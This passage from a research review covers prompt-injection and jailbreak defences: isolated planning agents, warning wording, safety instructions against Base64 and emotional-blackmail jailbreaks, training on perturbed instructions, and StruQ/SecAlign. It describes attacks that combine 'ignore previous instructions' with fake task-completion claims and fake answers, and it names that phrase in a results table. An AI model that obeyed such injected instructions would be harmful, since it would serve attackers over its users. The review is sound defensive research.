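Seip and colleagues also built a defence that uses a precise request. One model plans and acts, but software hides from it any part of the screen that an outsider could have written. Another model reads the hidden parts and can return only certain kinds of value, such as a package name or an email address. Before the planning model can see such a value or use it in an important action, software checks it against a trusted source, such as the user's request or contact list.

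None of the tested attacks succeeded against this system. Precise requests helped it finish tasks because they gave the software something to check values against. With specific requests, the system completed 99% of tasks using Qwen and all of them using GPT-5.6-Luna, compared with 83% and 62% with loose requests. The protection also makes the system much less able to complete ordinary tasks. On a small set of everyday desktop tasks without attacks, it completed 31–39%, compared with 58% for an unprotected agent.

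If a request is too vague to check, the system returns it to the user. It rejected all the generic requests, and Seip and colleagues supplied the loose versions instead. A request doesn't have to name the value, but it must describe the value well enough to be checked. For example, "Install the package that prints coloured output" passes, but "follow the instructions on screen" can't.

Asking for clarification can make an agent easier to attack, though. *ASPI* (2026) compared the same attacks during ordinary work and in replies to the agent's requests for information. Agents were more vulnerable when they were seeking clarification, plausibly because the hostile instruction arrives with an answer the agent needs and so looks relevant. Seip and colleagues' system asks the user for clarification before it starts work, which should avoid the problem as long as nobody else can write the reply.

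### Warnings, reminders and quotation marks

A developer can also tell the model in the prompt how to treat the material. In *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023) tested three ways of doing this on GPT-4. They used seven tasks, including spam detection and summarisation, as both the user's task and the attacker's, giving 49 pairs. Their strongest attack combined an order to disregard earlier instructions with a false claim that the user's task was finished.

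They measured success by the model's score on the attacker's task. Without a defence the average was 0.75. GPT-4 scored about 0.76 when it received the same tasks directly, so the attacker had almost complete control. These are the averages over the seven user tasks:

| Added wording | Score on the attacker's task | Lowest and highest, by user task | Change in score on the user's task without an attack |
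|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.73–0.76 | – |
| Quotation marks around the material | 0.48 | 0.29–0.72 | −0.08 |
| The user's task again, after the material | 0.46 | 0.26–0.70 | −0.06 |
| A warning that others may try to change the instruction | 0.38 | 0.13–0.73 | −0.02 |

The warning worked best and had the smallest downside, but attacks still achieved half of their original score. None of the three defences helped much when the user's task was to summarise a text. The model may detect an attack more easily when it is classifying spam, which permits only two answers, than when it is writing a summary, which can contain almost anything.

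The quotation marks lowered the average score without an attack mainly because of one task, grammar correction, where the score fell from 0.48 to zero. A fall to exactly zero looks more like a clash with the scoring method than a loss of ability, so the marks may harm performance less than the average suggests.

Worked examples of the user's task made little difference to the attack, although they had helped against altered instructions in PromptRobust. This fits the idea that examples help a model recognise the task, since injections don't succeed because the model fails to recognise it. GPT-4 received the instruction and the material in separately labelled messages throughout, but the labels didn't protect it. Developers have since trained models to give such labels more weight.

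Warnings also appeared to help in more recent tests. Liao and colleagues warned agents that web pages might contain malicious instructions and told them to keep to the user's objective. On the 50 tasks where attacks had succeeded most often, attack success rates fell to around 50% for both agents tested, from 94% for Operator with a compliant user and 100% for the computer-use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The warning may not explain the whole fall. If the original rates came from the same runs used to pick the tasks, the selection inflated them, and a repeat without any warning would probably have produced lower rates.

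*INFUSE* (2026) covers many more models (19) and reports 41,824 attacked runs across 40 long tasks and 56 attack scenarios. Strengthening the instructions was the most effective single defence it evaluated, though the effect on ordinary performance varied between models. More capable models weren't necessarily more resistant, so developers can't count on a newer model to make stronger instructions unnecessary.

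A warning probably works best against text that looks like an attack. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation that fraudsters use on people. For example, a polite email from a false address asking for a sales report contains nothing that a general warning would describe.

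Making the warning more specific can backfire. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) examined instructions for models that detect phishing, or fraudulent email that imitates a trustworthy sender. One instruction told models to focus on whether the sender's domain matched the domain in the link. Attackers who control both domains can presumably make them match, and GPT-4o-mini caught only 30.1% of the phishing from such attackers. A general-purpose instruction did 26.3 percentage points better on this kind of phishing. A developer who names one warning sign therefore needs to check that the model still looks for others.

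### A safety instruction against jailbreaks

Jailbreaks also test protective wording, although the user is the attacker, so no honest request competes with the hostile one. In *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations*, Machado, Macedo and colleagues (November 2025) sent 520 harmful requests to seven open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They varied whether the prompt included a safety instruction and whether it included an "instruction template". For most of the models, the safety instruction described a cautious and harmless assistant. The template told the model to begin with an agreeable phrase if it knew the answer. This helps the attack rather than clarifying the task, because a model that has begun by agreeing is more likely to continue.

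A judge model rated each answer from 1 (harmless) to 5 (harmful), and an attack counted as successful if the answer scored 3 or more. Machado and colleagues compared the ratings with a Mann–Whitney test, which ranks the answers from both conditions together and checks whether one condition tends to rank higher. They called a difference significant if the p-value was below 0.05, meaning a difference at least this large would arise less than 5% of the time if the text had no effect.

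They also repeated the analysis with a second judge, LlamaGuard, and a test for yes-or-no verdicts. These are the success rates without and with the safety instruction when the attacker encoded the request in Base64, a scheme that turns text into a string of letters and digits. The template was on in both conditions:

| Model | Main judge | Significant? | LlamaGuard | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
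| Llama-2 | 31.2% → 22.1% | Yes (p = 0.01) | 26% → 11% | Yes |
| Llama-3 | 6.5% → 1.5% | Yes (p = 0.0001) | 0.3% → 0.3% | No |
| Zephyr-DPO | 10.4% → 11.7% | No (p = 0.95) | 5% → 0.9% | Yes |
| Zephyr-SFT | 92.9% → 96.2% | Yes (p = 0.005) | 57% → 58% | No |
| Mistral-Anthropic | 16.5% → 8.3% | Yes (p = 0.00007) | 2% → 3% | No |
| Mistral-CAI | 84.0% → 84.8% | No (p = 0.39) | 57% → 61% | Yes |

(The seventh model, Vicuna, has no result because of missing data.)

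According to the main judge, the safety instruction significantly reduced attack success in three models and significantly increased it in one. Machado and colleagues describe the two judges' results as similar, though they warn that LlamaGuard gave unstable answers. Here, however, the judges agree on significance only for Llama-2. A significant p-value shows only that one judge's ratings changed, and another judge's ratings may not change in the same way.

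The benefit also depended on the attack. When the attack used a form of emotional blackmail instead of Base64, the safety instruction significantly reduced its success in four models, including Zephyr-SFT, but increased it from 8% to 15% in Mistral-Anthropic, according to the main judge. Under Base64, the instruction had increased success in Zephyr-SFT and reduced it in Mistral-Anthropic. The emotional blackmail figures and p-values for five models also appear in the table for an attack that adds random-looking text to the request. They match other results for emotional blackmail, so the error is probably in the random-text table.

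The template had larger effects. With Base64, success rates ranged from 1.5% to 96% with the template on and were below 1% with it off, a significant difference in all seven models. With an attack that tries 100 scrambled versions of each request, the difference was again significant in all seven, but the template raised the success rate in four models and lowered it in three. A developer who tests a safety instruction with only one attack and one prompt format could therefore easily misjudge whether it helps.

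## Does training on altered instructions make models more robust?

Training on altered instructions usually makes a model slightly more robust to similar alterations. The gain is often a percentage point of accuracy or less, and ordinary fine-tuning on clean instructions sometimes produces nearly the same gain. Larger improvements have come from training on the same question in several formats, and from having a model repair a damaged instruction before following it.

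### Three training objectives

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce a number called the loss. For a prompt x with the correct answer y, the usual loss is

ℓ(x, y) = −log p(y)

where p(y) is the probability that the model gives the correct answer after reading x. The loss is zero when the model is certain of the right answer, and it grows as that probability falls. Let x′ be an altered copy of x, and let P(x) be the model's probabilities for all possible answers. Each method below minimises a different quantity, averaged over the training examples:

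| Method | Quantity to minimise |
|---|---|
| Augmentation | (1 − ρ) × ℓ(x, y) + ρ × ℓ(x′, y) |
| Consistency training | ℓ(x, y) + λ × D(P(x), P(x′)) |
| Adversarial training | max ℓ(x′, y) over all x′ in A(x) |

In augmentation, ρ is the share of altered copies. In consistency training, D measures how much the model's answers to the two prompts differ, and λ is the weight on that difference. In adversarial training, A(x) is the set of alterations the model should withstand, and training includes a search for the worst of them.

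In the film-review example, the correct answer is NEGATIVE. Suppose the model gives that answer a probability of 0.9 under the original prompt and 99 of 100 altered copies, but a typo in the remaining copy lowers it to 0.2. The loss is 0.11 for each harmless copy and 1.61 for the harmful one. The average over the altered copies is only 0.12, so augmentation does little to correct the harmful case. Adversarial training targets the loss of 1.61 directly, provided the search finds that typo. Consistency training adds a penalty of 1.15 for the harmful copy if D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common choice, but this penalty is also averaged with 99 penalties of zero.

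Augmentation needs the least computation, and no more than ordinary fine-tuning if altered copies replace the originals, but the original answer must still be correct for every altered copy. Consistency training has to run the model on both the original and altered prompts. Its penalty doesn't depend on the correct answer. If the correct answer is NEGATIVE and the model gives it a probability of 0.2 under both prompts, the penalty is zero, and only the ordinary loss trains the model towards the correct answer.

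Adversarial training takes the most compute, since a search that tries 50 alterations needs about 50 extra runs per example. The search is also awkward because a program can't change a word gradually. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* that many methods therefore alter the model's internal vectors. The altered vectors may not correspond to any text a user could type.

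### Small gains from noisy instructions

Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, tested augmentation on four models with no previous instruction tuning: Qwen-2.5 with 7 and 72 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1 with 8 and 70 billion. They fine-tuned each model on about 123,000 examples, with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the instructions altered. They altered instructions by removing common words such as "the", by shuffling, deleting, replacing or inserting words, or by adding misspellings. Most of these alterations affected a quarter of the words in an instruction. They left the input unchanged, which avoids a problem in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, where altering the directive could also damage the input.

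These are the accuracies, in per cent, when Alajrami and colleagues altered every instruction in the test. "Altered" means that they had altered every training instruction too:

| Model | MMLU, no fine-tuning | MMLU, clean | MMLU, altered | BBH, no fine-tuning | BBH, clean | BBH, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 68.6 | 68.9 | 69.2 | 54.9 | 50.6 | 53.8 |
| Llama-8B | 60.8 | 60.7 | 61.2 | 55.0 | 56.5 | 56.8 |
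| Qwen-72B | 80.3 | 80.5 | 80.6 | 68.1 | 70.8 | 70.8 |
| Llama-70B | 68.5 | 71.4 | 72.8 | 68.1 | 70.1 | 70.8 |

Compared with fine-tuning on clean instructions, fine-tuning on altered instructions added 0.1 to 1.4 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 0 to 3.2 points on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of 23 difficult reasoning tasks. Accuracy on unaltered MMLU questions did not fall, and in Llama-70B it rose by half a point.

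Most of the accuracy loss remained, however. Altering the MMLU instructions lowered accuracy by 5.1 to 6.7 points after fine-tuning on clean instructions, and by 4.8 to 5.8 points after fine-tuning on altered ones.

Alajrami and colleagues illustrate the benefit of training on altered instructions with Qwen-7B, which scored 0.5 points higher on MMLU than it did before any fine-tuning, in a test with 75% of the instructions altered. Fine-tuning on clean instructions raised the score by 0.2 points, so the alterations added 0.3.

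The largest gain on BBH is also less impressive than it looks, because fine-tuning on unaltered instructions had lowered Qwen-7B's score from 54.9% to 50.6%. With half of the training instructions altered, the model scored 54.8%, so the alterations prevented the drop but didn't make the model more robust than it was before fine-tuning. When the model had to answer without reasoning step by step, it scored lower with half of the training instructions altered (41.9%) than with none altered (43.2%).

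Alajrami and colleagues report that training on altered instructions helped the larger models substantially and the smaller ones inconsistently. Llama-70B's results match that account, but Qwen-72B gained only 0.1 points on MMLU and nothing on BBH.

They also tested the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but those scores probably contain an error. Before fine-tuning, Qwen-7B scored 79.9% with no instructions altered, 12.5% with a quarter altered and 42.7% with all altered. Altering more instructions shouldn't raise the score, but from a quarter upwards the scores rise almost in proportion to the share altered, as they would if the scoring program had marked every problem with unaltered instructions wrong.

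#### Learning to ignore the instruction

Training cannot recover all of the lost accuracy, because some perturbations change what the question asks. In one BBH question, a word replacement turned "correct adjective order" into "following adjective order", so the question no longer asked for the correct order. Alajrami and colleagues counted the model's answer as wrong, although a human would also have had to guess.

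In a smaller experiment, the researchers shuffled all the words in every training instruction. Llama-8B still did about as well on normal tests as when trained on readable instructions, and slightly better on some. They suggest that the model can often infer the task from the input, for example when a question is followed by four options.

Learning to rely less on instructions helps a model when an instruction contains a typo, but the model might also miss a real difference between two instructions, such as a request for the wrong option instead of the right one. Contrastive instruction tuning, a 2024 method by Yan and colleagues, is meant to prevent this. According to Alajrami and colleagues, it brings the model's internal vectors closer together for prompts with the same meaning and keeps them distinct for prompts with different meanings.

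### Code models gained mostly from ordinary fine-tuning

Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, compared more kinds of alteration. They started with six base models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, two of which are CodeLlama-7B at different numerical precisions. To compare the alterations, they fine-tuned 14 variants of each model. One variant was trained on 30,087 clean programming tasks, nine on a single kind of alteration each, and four on mixtures.

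Liu, Foundjem and colleagues altered only the ordinary-language description of the task. At the character level, they introduced typos, swapped letters and changed capitals. At the word level, they inserted or substituted synonyms and changed word endings. At the sentence level, they translated the description into another language and back, or changed its tense.

The main test was HumanEval, a set of Python problems with automatic checks, of which they used 161. These are the average results for the six base models, where "altered" means fine-tuning on a mixture of all nine alterations:

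| Test | No fine-tuning | Clean fine-tuning | Altered fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved, clean descriptions | 26.1% | 30.9% | 29.9% |
| Solved, altered descriptions | 6.2% | 26.3% | 26.8% |
| Relative loss from the alterations | 78.2% | 12.8% | 8.2% |

Fine-tuning on altered descriptions raised accuracy on altered descriptions by 20.6 points, but fine-tuning on clean ones raised it by 20.1. The strongest statistical result in the paper, with a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻²¹, compares fine-tuned models with base models, so it mainly reflects the benefit of fine-tuning in general. Choi similarly found that fine-tuning small models on one fixed instruction made them less sensitive to paraphrases.

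The remaining half a point comes from the two versions of CodeLlama, which gained 3.9 and 1.7 points over clean fine-tuning. DeepSeek-Coder lost 2.8 points, and the other three models changed by 0.4 points or less.

#### The cost to clean accuracy

Liu, Foundjem and colleagues judge robustness mainly by relative loss, which fell from 12.8% to 8.2%. But this measure can also improve when a model gets worse on clean task descriptions, because it then has less accuracy to lose. The average accuracies in the table give a fall from 14.9% to 10.4%, which differs slightly from the printed figures because those average the losses of the individual models. If clean accuracy had stayed at 30.9%, the relative loss would have fallen only to 13.3%, so more than half of the improvement came from doing worse on clean descriptions.

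The loss of clean accuracy averaged 1 point. The largest loss was 2.4 points, in CodeLlama-7B at full precision. A developer can limit this loss by keeping some clean examples. Liu, Foundjem and colleagues found the best balance with 50–70% of the training examples altered. Doubling the amount of training data also reduced the relative loss by 25–35% in four of the six models, but tripling it brought no further benefit in most of them.

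These results may not apply to other programming languages. Performance fell notably in preliminary tests in Java and C++, possibly because the training data contained fewer examples in those languages.

### Does practice with one alteration help with others?

Practice with one type of alteration sometimes helps with others, but it can also make a model worse at them. Liu, Foundjem and colleagues give the most detail for StarCoderBase-1B, their smallest model. These are the shares of HumanEval problems it solved, in per cent:

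| Fine-tuning data | Clean test | Character changes | Word changes | Sentence changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 21.3 | 14.3 | 18.4 | 18.9 |
| Character changes | 17.9 | 15.6 | 15.2 | 16.6 |
| Word changes | 17.1 | 14.5 | 16.5 | 16.8 |
| Sentence changes | 20.7 | 15.2 | 17.6 | 20.0 |
| All three mixed | 20.2 | 16.6 | 18.5 | 19.2 |

Training on character changes made the model better at handling character changes but worse at handling word and sentence changes than clean training did. Training on word changes lowered accuracy on descriptions with word changes from 18.4% to 16.5%. The relative loss from word changes still improved from 13.6% to 3.5%, because accuracy on clean descriptions had fallen by more than 4 points. A developer who looked only at relative loss would have chosen a model that solved fewer problems on both clean and word-changed descriptions.

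Training on the mixture did at least as well as clean training on all three altered tests and 1.1 points worse on the clean one. One point corresponds to fewer than two of the 161 problems, so the smaller differences in this table could easily be noise. Still, a mixture seems the safest choice for a developer who doesn't know which errors users will make.

Transfer varied even among the three character-level changes. Training on typos or swapped letters raised accuracy on descriptions with changed capitals from 14.8% to about 16%. But none of the three kinds of training improved accuracy on typos or swapped letters. After training on typos, for example, the model solved 16.8% of problems with typos, compared with 17.5% after clean training.

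Across all six base models, training on character changes or on the full mixture reduced relative loss most consistently. Training on sentence changes had no statistically significant effect (p = 0.46). This ranking is based on relative loss, so it shares that measure's weakness. In StarCoderBase-1B, training on sentence changes preserved clean accuracy better than training on any other altered dataset.

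### Keeping every part of the answer stable

Consistency training usually compares whole answers. Prompt perturbation consistency learning, which Qiang and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure the difference between the model's outputs. Li and colleagues argue that comparing whole answers can miss a serious local error. For example, a typo in an article about a medical trial might leave the wording of the model's summary nearly unchanged but alter the number of patients.

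Their method, S²R², splits the answers to the clean and altered prompts into segments at punctuation marks. It then matches the segments by meaning and gives each one a drift score, d, which is higher when the meaning has changed more. For U segments, the penalty is

L = (1/U) × Σ d + (1/β) × log Σ exp(β × d)

The first term is the average drift, and the second is close to the drift of the worst segment when β is large. If three segments have a drift of 0 and the fourth has a drift of 0.8, the first term is 0.2, but with β = 10 the second is 0.8. The training therefore concentrates on the damaged segment. S²R² also penalises large changes to the model's weights.

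Li and colleagues tested S²R² on summarisation with three fairly old models, BART-base, T5-base and Mistral-7B. They altered the articles rather than the instructions, so their results concern changes to the input more than changes to the instructions. They measured the relative drop in ROUGE-L, a score for overlap with a reference summary, and how much the meaning of the model's summary changed.

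S²R² had mixed results compared with SMART, an older method that combines consistency training with adversarial training. With Mistral-7B on biomedical articles, the average loss of ROUGE-L was 7.5% for S²R² and 12.4% for SMART, but the meaning of the summaries changed more with S²R². With BART-base on XSum, a set of news articles, S²R² had a slightly larger loss and a slightly smaller change in meaning.

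The paper's most striking figure is an 81% smaller loss with BART-base on another set of news articles, CNN/DailyMail. The paper reports an average loss of 0.12% for S²R², but the three figures behind it are 0.06%, 0.15% and 0.57%, which average 0.26%. The reported average would be right if the 0.06% and 0.15% were gains. Ignoring whether each figure is a gain or a loss, the reduction is about 60%, from a loss that was already below 1%.

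S²R² did better when Li and colleagues trained the model on one dataset and tested it on another. They combined their measures into a single instability score, weighted mostly towards changes in meaning. When they trained BART-base on CNN/DailyMail and tested it on biomedical articles, the score was 0.19 with S²R² and 0.33 with SMART. This suggests some of the stability carries over to a new subject.

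But stable summaries can still be bad, and the paper's tables don't include the quality of the summaries on clean articles. This matters most for T5-base, where typos changed under 8% of the words in the summaries but changed ROUGE-L by 32%. A very low starting score could explain this, because even a tiny change would be a large percentage of it.

### The same question in several formats

Training on a broader kind of alteration, changes to the question format, produced larger gains. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, collected 11,842 multiple-choice questions and used language models to rewrite them as true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions. Each question had three paraphrases in each format, and a model counted as solving the question in that format if it answered at least two correctly.

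These are the results for GLM4-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, on questions it hadn't seen in training:

| Fine-tuning data | Solved in at least one format | Solved in all four formats |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 12.1% |
| Multiple choice only | 81.6% | 12.1% |
| 30% of questions in all formats, chosen at random | 90.4% | 17.0% |
| 30% of questions in all formats, chosen for inconsistency | 90.2% | 17.8% |
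| Every question in all formats | 92.2% | 19.6% |

The multiple-choice dataset had the same number of examples as the two 30% datasets, so the extra gain from the 30% datasets came from variety, not more training. Rewriting 30% of the questions was enough to get most of the benefit. Training on every format raised GLM4-9B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 47.7% to 52.7%, almost as much as training on multiple choice alone (53.2%).

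The results with Llama-3.1-8B were similar. The share of questions it solved in all four formats rose from 6.7% to 13.4% with full multi-format training, but only to 6.8% with training on multiple choice alone. However, when 30% of the training questions were in all formats, choosing the most inconsistent questions for this worked worse than choosing at random (11.9% against 13.0%), the reverse of the result for GLM4-9B.

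Solving a question in all four formats depends on more than robustness to changes in wording. A true-or-false question can be easy to guess, while an open question requires the model to recall the answer, so a model that passes one and fails the other may not know the subject well. The test also used the same four formats as the training. On BBH, which has different questions, full multi-format training raised accuracy by 0.9 points on multiple choice, 0.1 on true-or-false and 1.2 on open questions.

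A larger model was more robust even without this training. GLM4-32B solved 26.0% of the questions in all four formats before any fine-tuning, well above the smaller model's best result. Multi-format training raised its score to 31.1%, so the larger model still benefited from it.

Varied formats can also help without training. In *Towards LLMs Robustness to Changes in Prompt Format Styles*, Ngweta, Kate and colleagues (2025) gave each worked example in a few-shot prompt a different style and asked the model to rewrite it in another. On one dataset, this narrowed the gap between Llama-2-13b's best and worst formats by 46%. On another, Llama-3-70B's accuracy rose from 14–23% to 71–80%, although the gap hardly changed. Ordinary examples did better in at least three combinations of model and dataset, and the researchers don't know why.

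### Repairing the instruction first

A model can also correct a damaged instruction before it starts the task. In *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) compared this approach, which they call self-denoising, with several others. They tested Llama 3 8B Instruct and Flan-T5 Large on three binary classification tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical. For each task, they took six instructions from the PromptBench library and damaged them with two automatic attacks, one that edits characters and one that replaces words.

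The methods work as follows:

- **Repair:** The model receives the damaged instruction, along with three examples of damaged and restored instructions, and restores it. It repeats this until the text stops changing, up to five times.
- **Fine-tuned repair:** The procedure is the same, but the model doing the repair has had extra training on about 2,900 pairs of damaged and clean texts.
- **Ensembling:** The model writes five versions of the instruction, answers under each one, and takes a majority vote.
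- **Representation alignment:** Training on the same 2,900 pairs brings the model's internal vectors for damaged and clean instructions closer together. This is a form of consistency training.
- **Perplexity smoothing:** Software replaces important words in the instruction to make the text more predictable.

These are the relative losses of accuracy, averaged over models and tasks:

| Method | Loss, character changes | Loss, word changes | Reduction in average loss |
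|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 7.7% | 17.4% | – |
| Perplexity smoothing | 11.0% | 18.2% | −16.3% |
| Ensembling | 3.7% | 13.0% | 33.3% |
| Representation alignment | 5.3% | 11.3% | 33.8% |
| Repair | 1.5% | 12.5% | 44.3% |
| Fine-tuned repair | 3.0% | 7.2% | 59.2% |

Fine-tuned repair was the best method on average. It did much better than representation alignment, which used the same training data, so those examples were more useful for teaching a model to restore the text than for teaching it to tolerate the alterations. However, Agrawal and colleagues didn't test ordinary augmentation, which means fine-tuning on altered instructions, so their experiment can't show whether repair works better than augmentation.

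The 59.2% may be optimistic because the training pairs, though drawn from different datasets than the test, included damage from both attacks used in the test. The fine-tuned model left twice as much loss from character changes as the untrained one. This may be partly because most of its training pairs were general sentences rather than instructions.

Even the version without fine-tuning had some help. Its three examples appear to come from the word-replacement attack, which had turned "given pair of sentences" into "made coupling of condemns". The repair request also listed words that the model must not change, presumably the answer labels, which the attack also left alone. A model without such hints might repair the wrong words.

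Perplexity smoothing probably made things worse because perplexity is a poor guide to meaning, as it was in Zheng and colleagues' filter. Replacing a strange word with a common one can make an instruction fluent but change the task.

Repair is more promising for obvious damage than as a general step before every request. It succeeded when Agrawal and colleagues asked a model to restore a short classification instruction and showed it what that looks like. Cao and colleagues' finding that Llama-2-70B-chat lowered its own scores by rewriting requests seems to conflict with this success, but their model was asked to improve varied user requests that had no damage to undo.

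None of the methods reduced accuracy much on clean instructions. Accuracy was 80.1% without a defence, 80.0% with repair and 79.1% with fine-tuned repair. Repair adds at least one extra run of the model for each new instruction. If a developer uses one fixed instruction for every input, it only needs to be repaired once, and a human could proofread it instead.

### Random alterations and deliberate search

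Except for Agrawal and colleagues, these researchers all tested their training on alterations that weren't chosen for the damage they do. Liu, Foundjem and colleagues describe an attacker who tries different prompts until the model writes bad code, but they made their test alterations in advance. Such tests give little indication of the worst error an attacker could find.

This gap is hard to close with random examples because so many alterations are possible. A 50-letter instruction can be altered in 1,250 ways by substituting one letter and in more than 765,000 ways by substituting two. A training set with a few altered copies of each instruction covers almost none of these, so any protection depends on how well the model generalises. The uneven transfer in StarCoderBase-1B suggests that developers shouldn't assume it will generalise well.

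Agrawal and colleagues' attacks do search. They alter the instruction in several ways, keep the version that lowers accuracy most, and repeat from there until they reach a limit on the number of attempts. In symbols, the attack looks for

i* = arg max G(i′)

where i′ is a permitted alteration of the instruction and G(i′) is the damage it does. This is the same maximum as in adversarial training, but here it serves only to make the test harder. Their definition of the attack doesn't refer to the defence, so the search presumably targeted the unprotected model and not the model with its repair step.

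Zhu and colleagues used a similar search in PromptRobust, and they warn that attacks with access to a model's weights might find worse prompts. None of these studies trained a model on the worst wording that a search of real text could find. SMART comes closest, but it alters internal vectors rather than wording. The training in *Same Question, Different Words* targeted the worst of a set of paraphrases, but an attacker could try many more.

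## Does it help to aim the training at particular parts of the prompt?

Nobody seems to have tested whether aiming the training at particular parts of the prompt helps. Searches of recent preprints found no experiment comparing a model trained on alterations chosen by component with one trained on alterations spread evenly over the prompt, though a developer may have run one privately. The best-tested related methods divide a prompt by who wrote each part and train the model to ignore instructions in the parts that outsiders can write. This works well against simple injections, but it teaches a different skill from understanding a task instruction that has been altered.

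### Partial tests of the idea

Some of the experiments on untargeted training provide part of the missing comparison. Alajrami and colleagues altered only the instruction, and Liu, Foundjem and colleagues altered only the task description, but neither team also trained models with a different part of the prompt altered.

*How Many Data Samples is an Additional Instruction Worth?* (2022) tested changes to particular components of the prompt without aiming the training at any of them. Its models learned each task from several versions of the instructions. At test time, the researchers removed the task definition, removed all the examples, or changed the order of the examples, none of which had happened in training. These models were robust to all three changes, whereas models trained on a single version of the instructions did worse than on the unchanged test. Varying the instructions without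 targeting any component therefore gave some protection against losing a whole component. Much of this evidence comes from models trained on the task they were tested on, which may have needed the definition less than a general-purpose model would.

*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) tested training on varied instructions with OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot's movements from a camera image and a written instruction. The training kept the recorded movements as the correct answers but replaced the instructions with paraphrases, using 210 phrasings for ten tasks. A control model had the same data, settings and number of training steps, but only the original instructions. On a second set of tasks, where only the instruction tells the robot what to do, paraphrasing lowered the control's success rate by 43.6 percentage points and that of the model trained on paraphrases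 by 4.0 points. Adding a consistency penalty made no measurable difference.

This gain is far larger than the roughly one-point gain that Alajrami and colleagues found in language models. The training used about 21 phrasings for each of ten tasks, which probably covered most of the ways to ask for them. That coverage isn't possible for a general-purpose assistant. The study also had no group trained on changes to anything other than the instruction, so it can't show that aiming at the instruction mattered.

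#### Weighting by sensitivity

*Beyond Magic Words* (Wan, Fu and colleagues, 2025) compares even and weighted alterations, but uses them to improve prompts rather than train models. Its program, TARE, paraphrases a prompt several times and finds the paraphrase on which the model does worst. A second model then suggests better prompts, and TARE keeps the one whose worst paraphrase gives the best results.

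TARE treats all parts of the prompt alike. A second version, ATARE, first estimates how sensitive each part is:

s_j = max [L(p′) − L(p)]₊

Here p is the current prompt, p′ is any tested paraphrase that changes part j, and L is the model's loss. The plus sign means that negative values count as zero. ATARE turns these scores into weights w_j that add up to about 1. The probability that it alters part j is proportional to (1/w_j)^β, where β is at least 1. If β is 1, ATARE alters a persona with a weight of 0.2 three times as often as a rule about output with a weight of 0.6.

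Wan and colleagues tested TARE and ATARE on four reasoning tasks with five models, using two models to write the suggestions. In these 40 comparisons, ATARE's final prompt was more accurate than TARE's in 24, equally accurate in nine and less accurate in seven. The average gain was 1.0 percentage point, and a quarter of the total gain came from a single comparison, in which Llama 3 8B gained 10.2 points at tracking shuffled objects. These figures measure the accuracy of the finished prompt, but not how much of that accuracy would remain after further rewording.

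ATARE's weighting also conflicts with the advice of Zheng and colleagues, which would lead a developer to alter the sensitive parts of a prompt more. ATARE alters them less, because a careless change there can easily change the task. Altering them more might still be right for training, where the aim is to expose the model to difficult cases, but it would also put more wrong answers into the training data.

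### Training a model which text to obey

Defences against prompt injection provide much stronger evidence that training can make a model treat parts of a prompt differently. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) splits each prompt into an instruction from the developer and data, such as an email to classify. Software marks the boundary with reserved tokens and deletes any imitations of them from the data. The model learns to follow the developer's instruction and ignore any instructions in the data.

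For this training, Chen, Piet and colleagues took an ordinary dataset of instructions and answers. They left half of the examples clean. In a quarter, they added an instruction from another example to the end of the data. In the last quarter, they also put a fake answer before the added instruction, as if the model had already finished the user's task. Examples with no data stayed clean. The training always rewarded answering the developer's instruction.

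*SecAlign*, by Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), uses similar inputs but also gives the model an answer to avoid. Their own illustration starts with two unrelated examples from a dataset:

| Part | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Please generate a python function for the provided task. | Do dinosaurs exist? |
| Data | Determine whether a number is prime. | (none) |
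| Answer | A function called is_prime | No, dinosaurs are extinct. |

Software combines them as follows:

1. It copies the second instruction to the end of the first example's data, which now reads "Determine whether a number is prime. Do dinosaurs exist?"
2. It leaves the first instruction as it was.
3. It sets the is_prime function as the preferred answer.
4. It sets the sentence about dinosaurs as the rejected answer.

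StruQ uses the first three steps. Neither method needs anyone to write attacks or label answers, because all the text is already in the dataset. The injected question is also ordinary, so the model has to learn to recognise attacks by where the instruction appears rather than by suspicious content. Chen, Piet and colleagues suspect that this is one reason StruQ did better than BIPIA, an earlier method whose injected instructions came from a different source than its real ones.

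#### Why a rejected answer helps

Let x be the prompt with the injection, y₁ the preferred answer and y₂ the rejected one. StruQ minimises −log p(y₁ given x), the ordinary loss. SecAlign minimises

−log σ( β × [ Δ log p(y₁) − Δ log p(y₂) ] )

where Δ is the change in an answer's log probability since the start of training, and σ is the function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. At the start both changes are zero, so the loss is log 2, or 0.69. With β at 0.1, the value used in SecAlign, raising the preferred answer's log probability by 2 lowers the loss to 0.60. Also lowering the rejected answer's by 20 brings the loss down to 0.11.

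The ordinary loss does not directly penalise the injected answer, y₂. With so many possible answers, making one more probable has little effect on the probability of any other. In tests on Llama-7B, StruQ reduced the average log probability of the injected answer to about −140, while SecAlign reduced it to about −300.

#### Results and costs

StruQ stopped almost all the hand-written attacks that Chen, Piet and colleagues tried. These are the attack success rates for two small models before and after training:

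| Attack | Llama-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instruction only | 6% → 0% | 5% → 0% |
| Extra instruction after "ignore previous instructions" | 12% → 0% | 11% → 0% |
| Fake answer, then a new instruction, with the real boundary markers | 96% → 0% | 96% → 0% |

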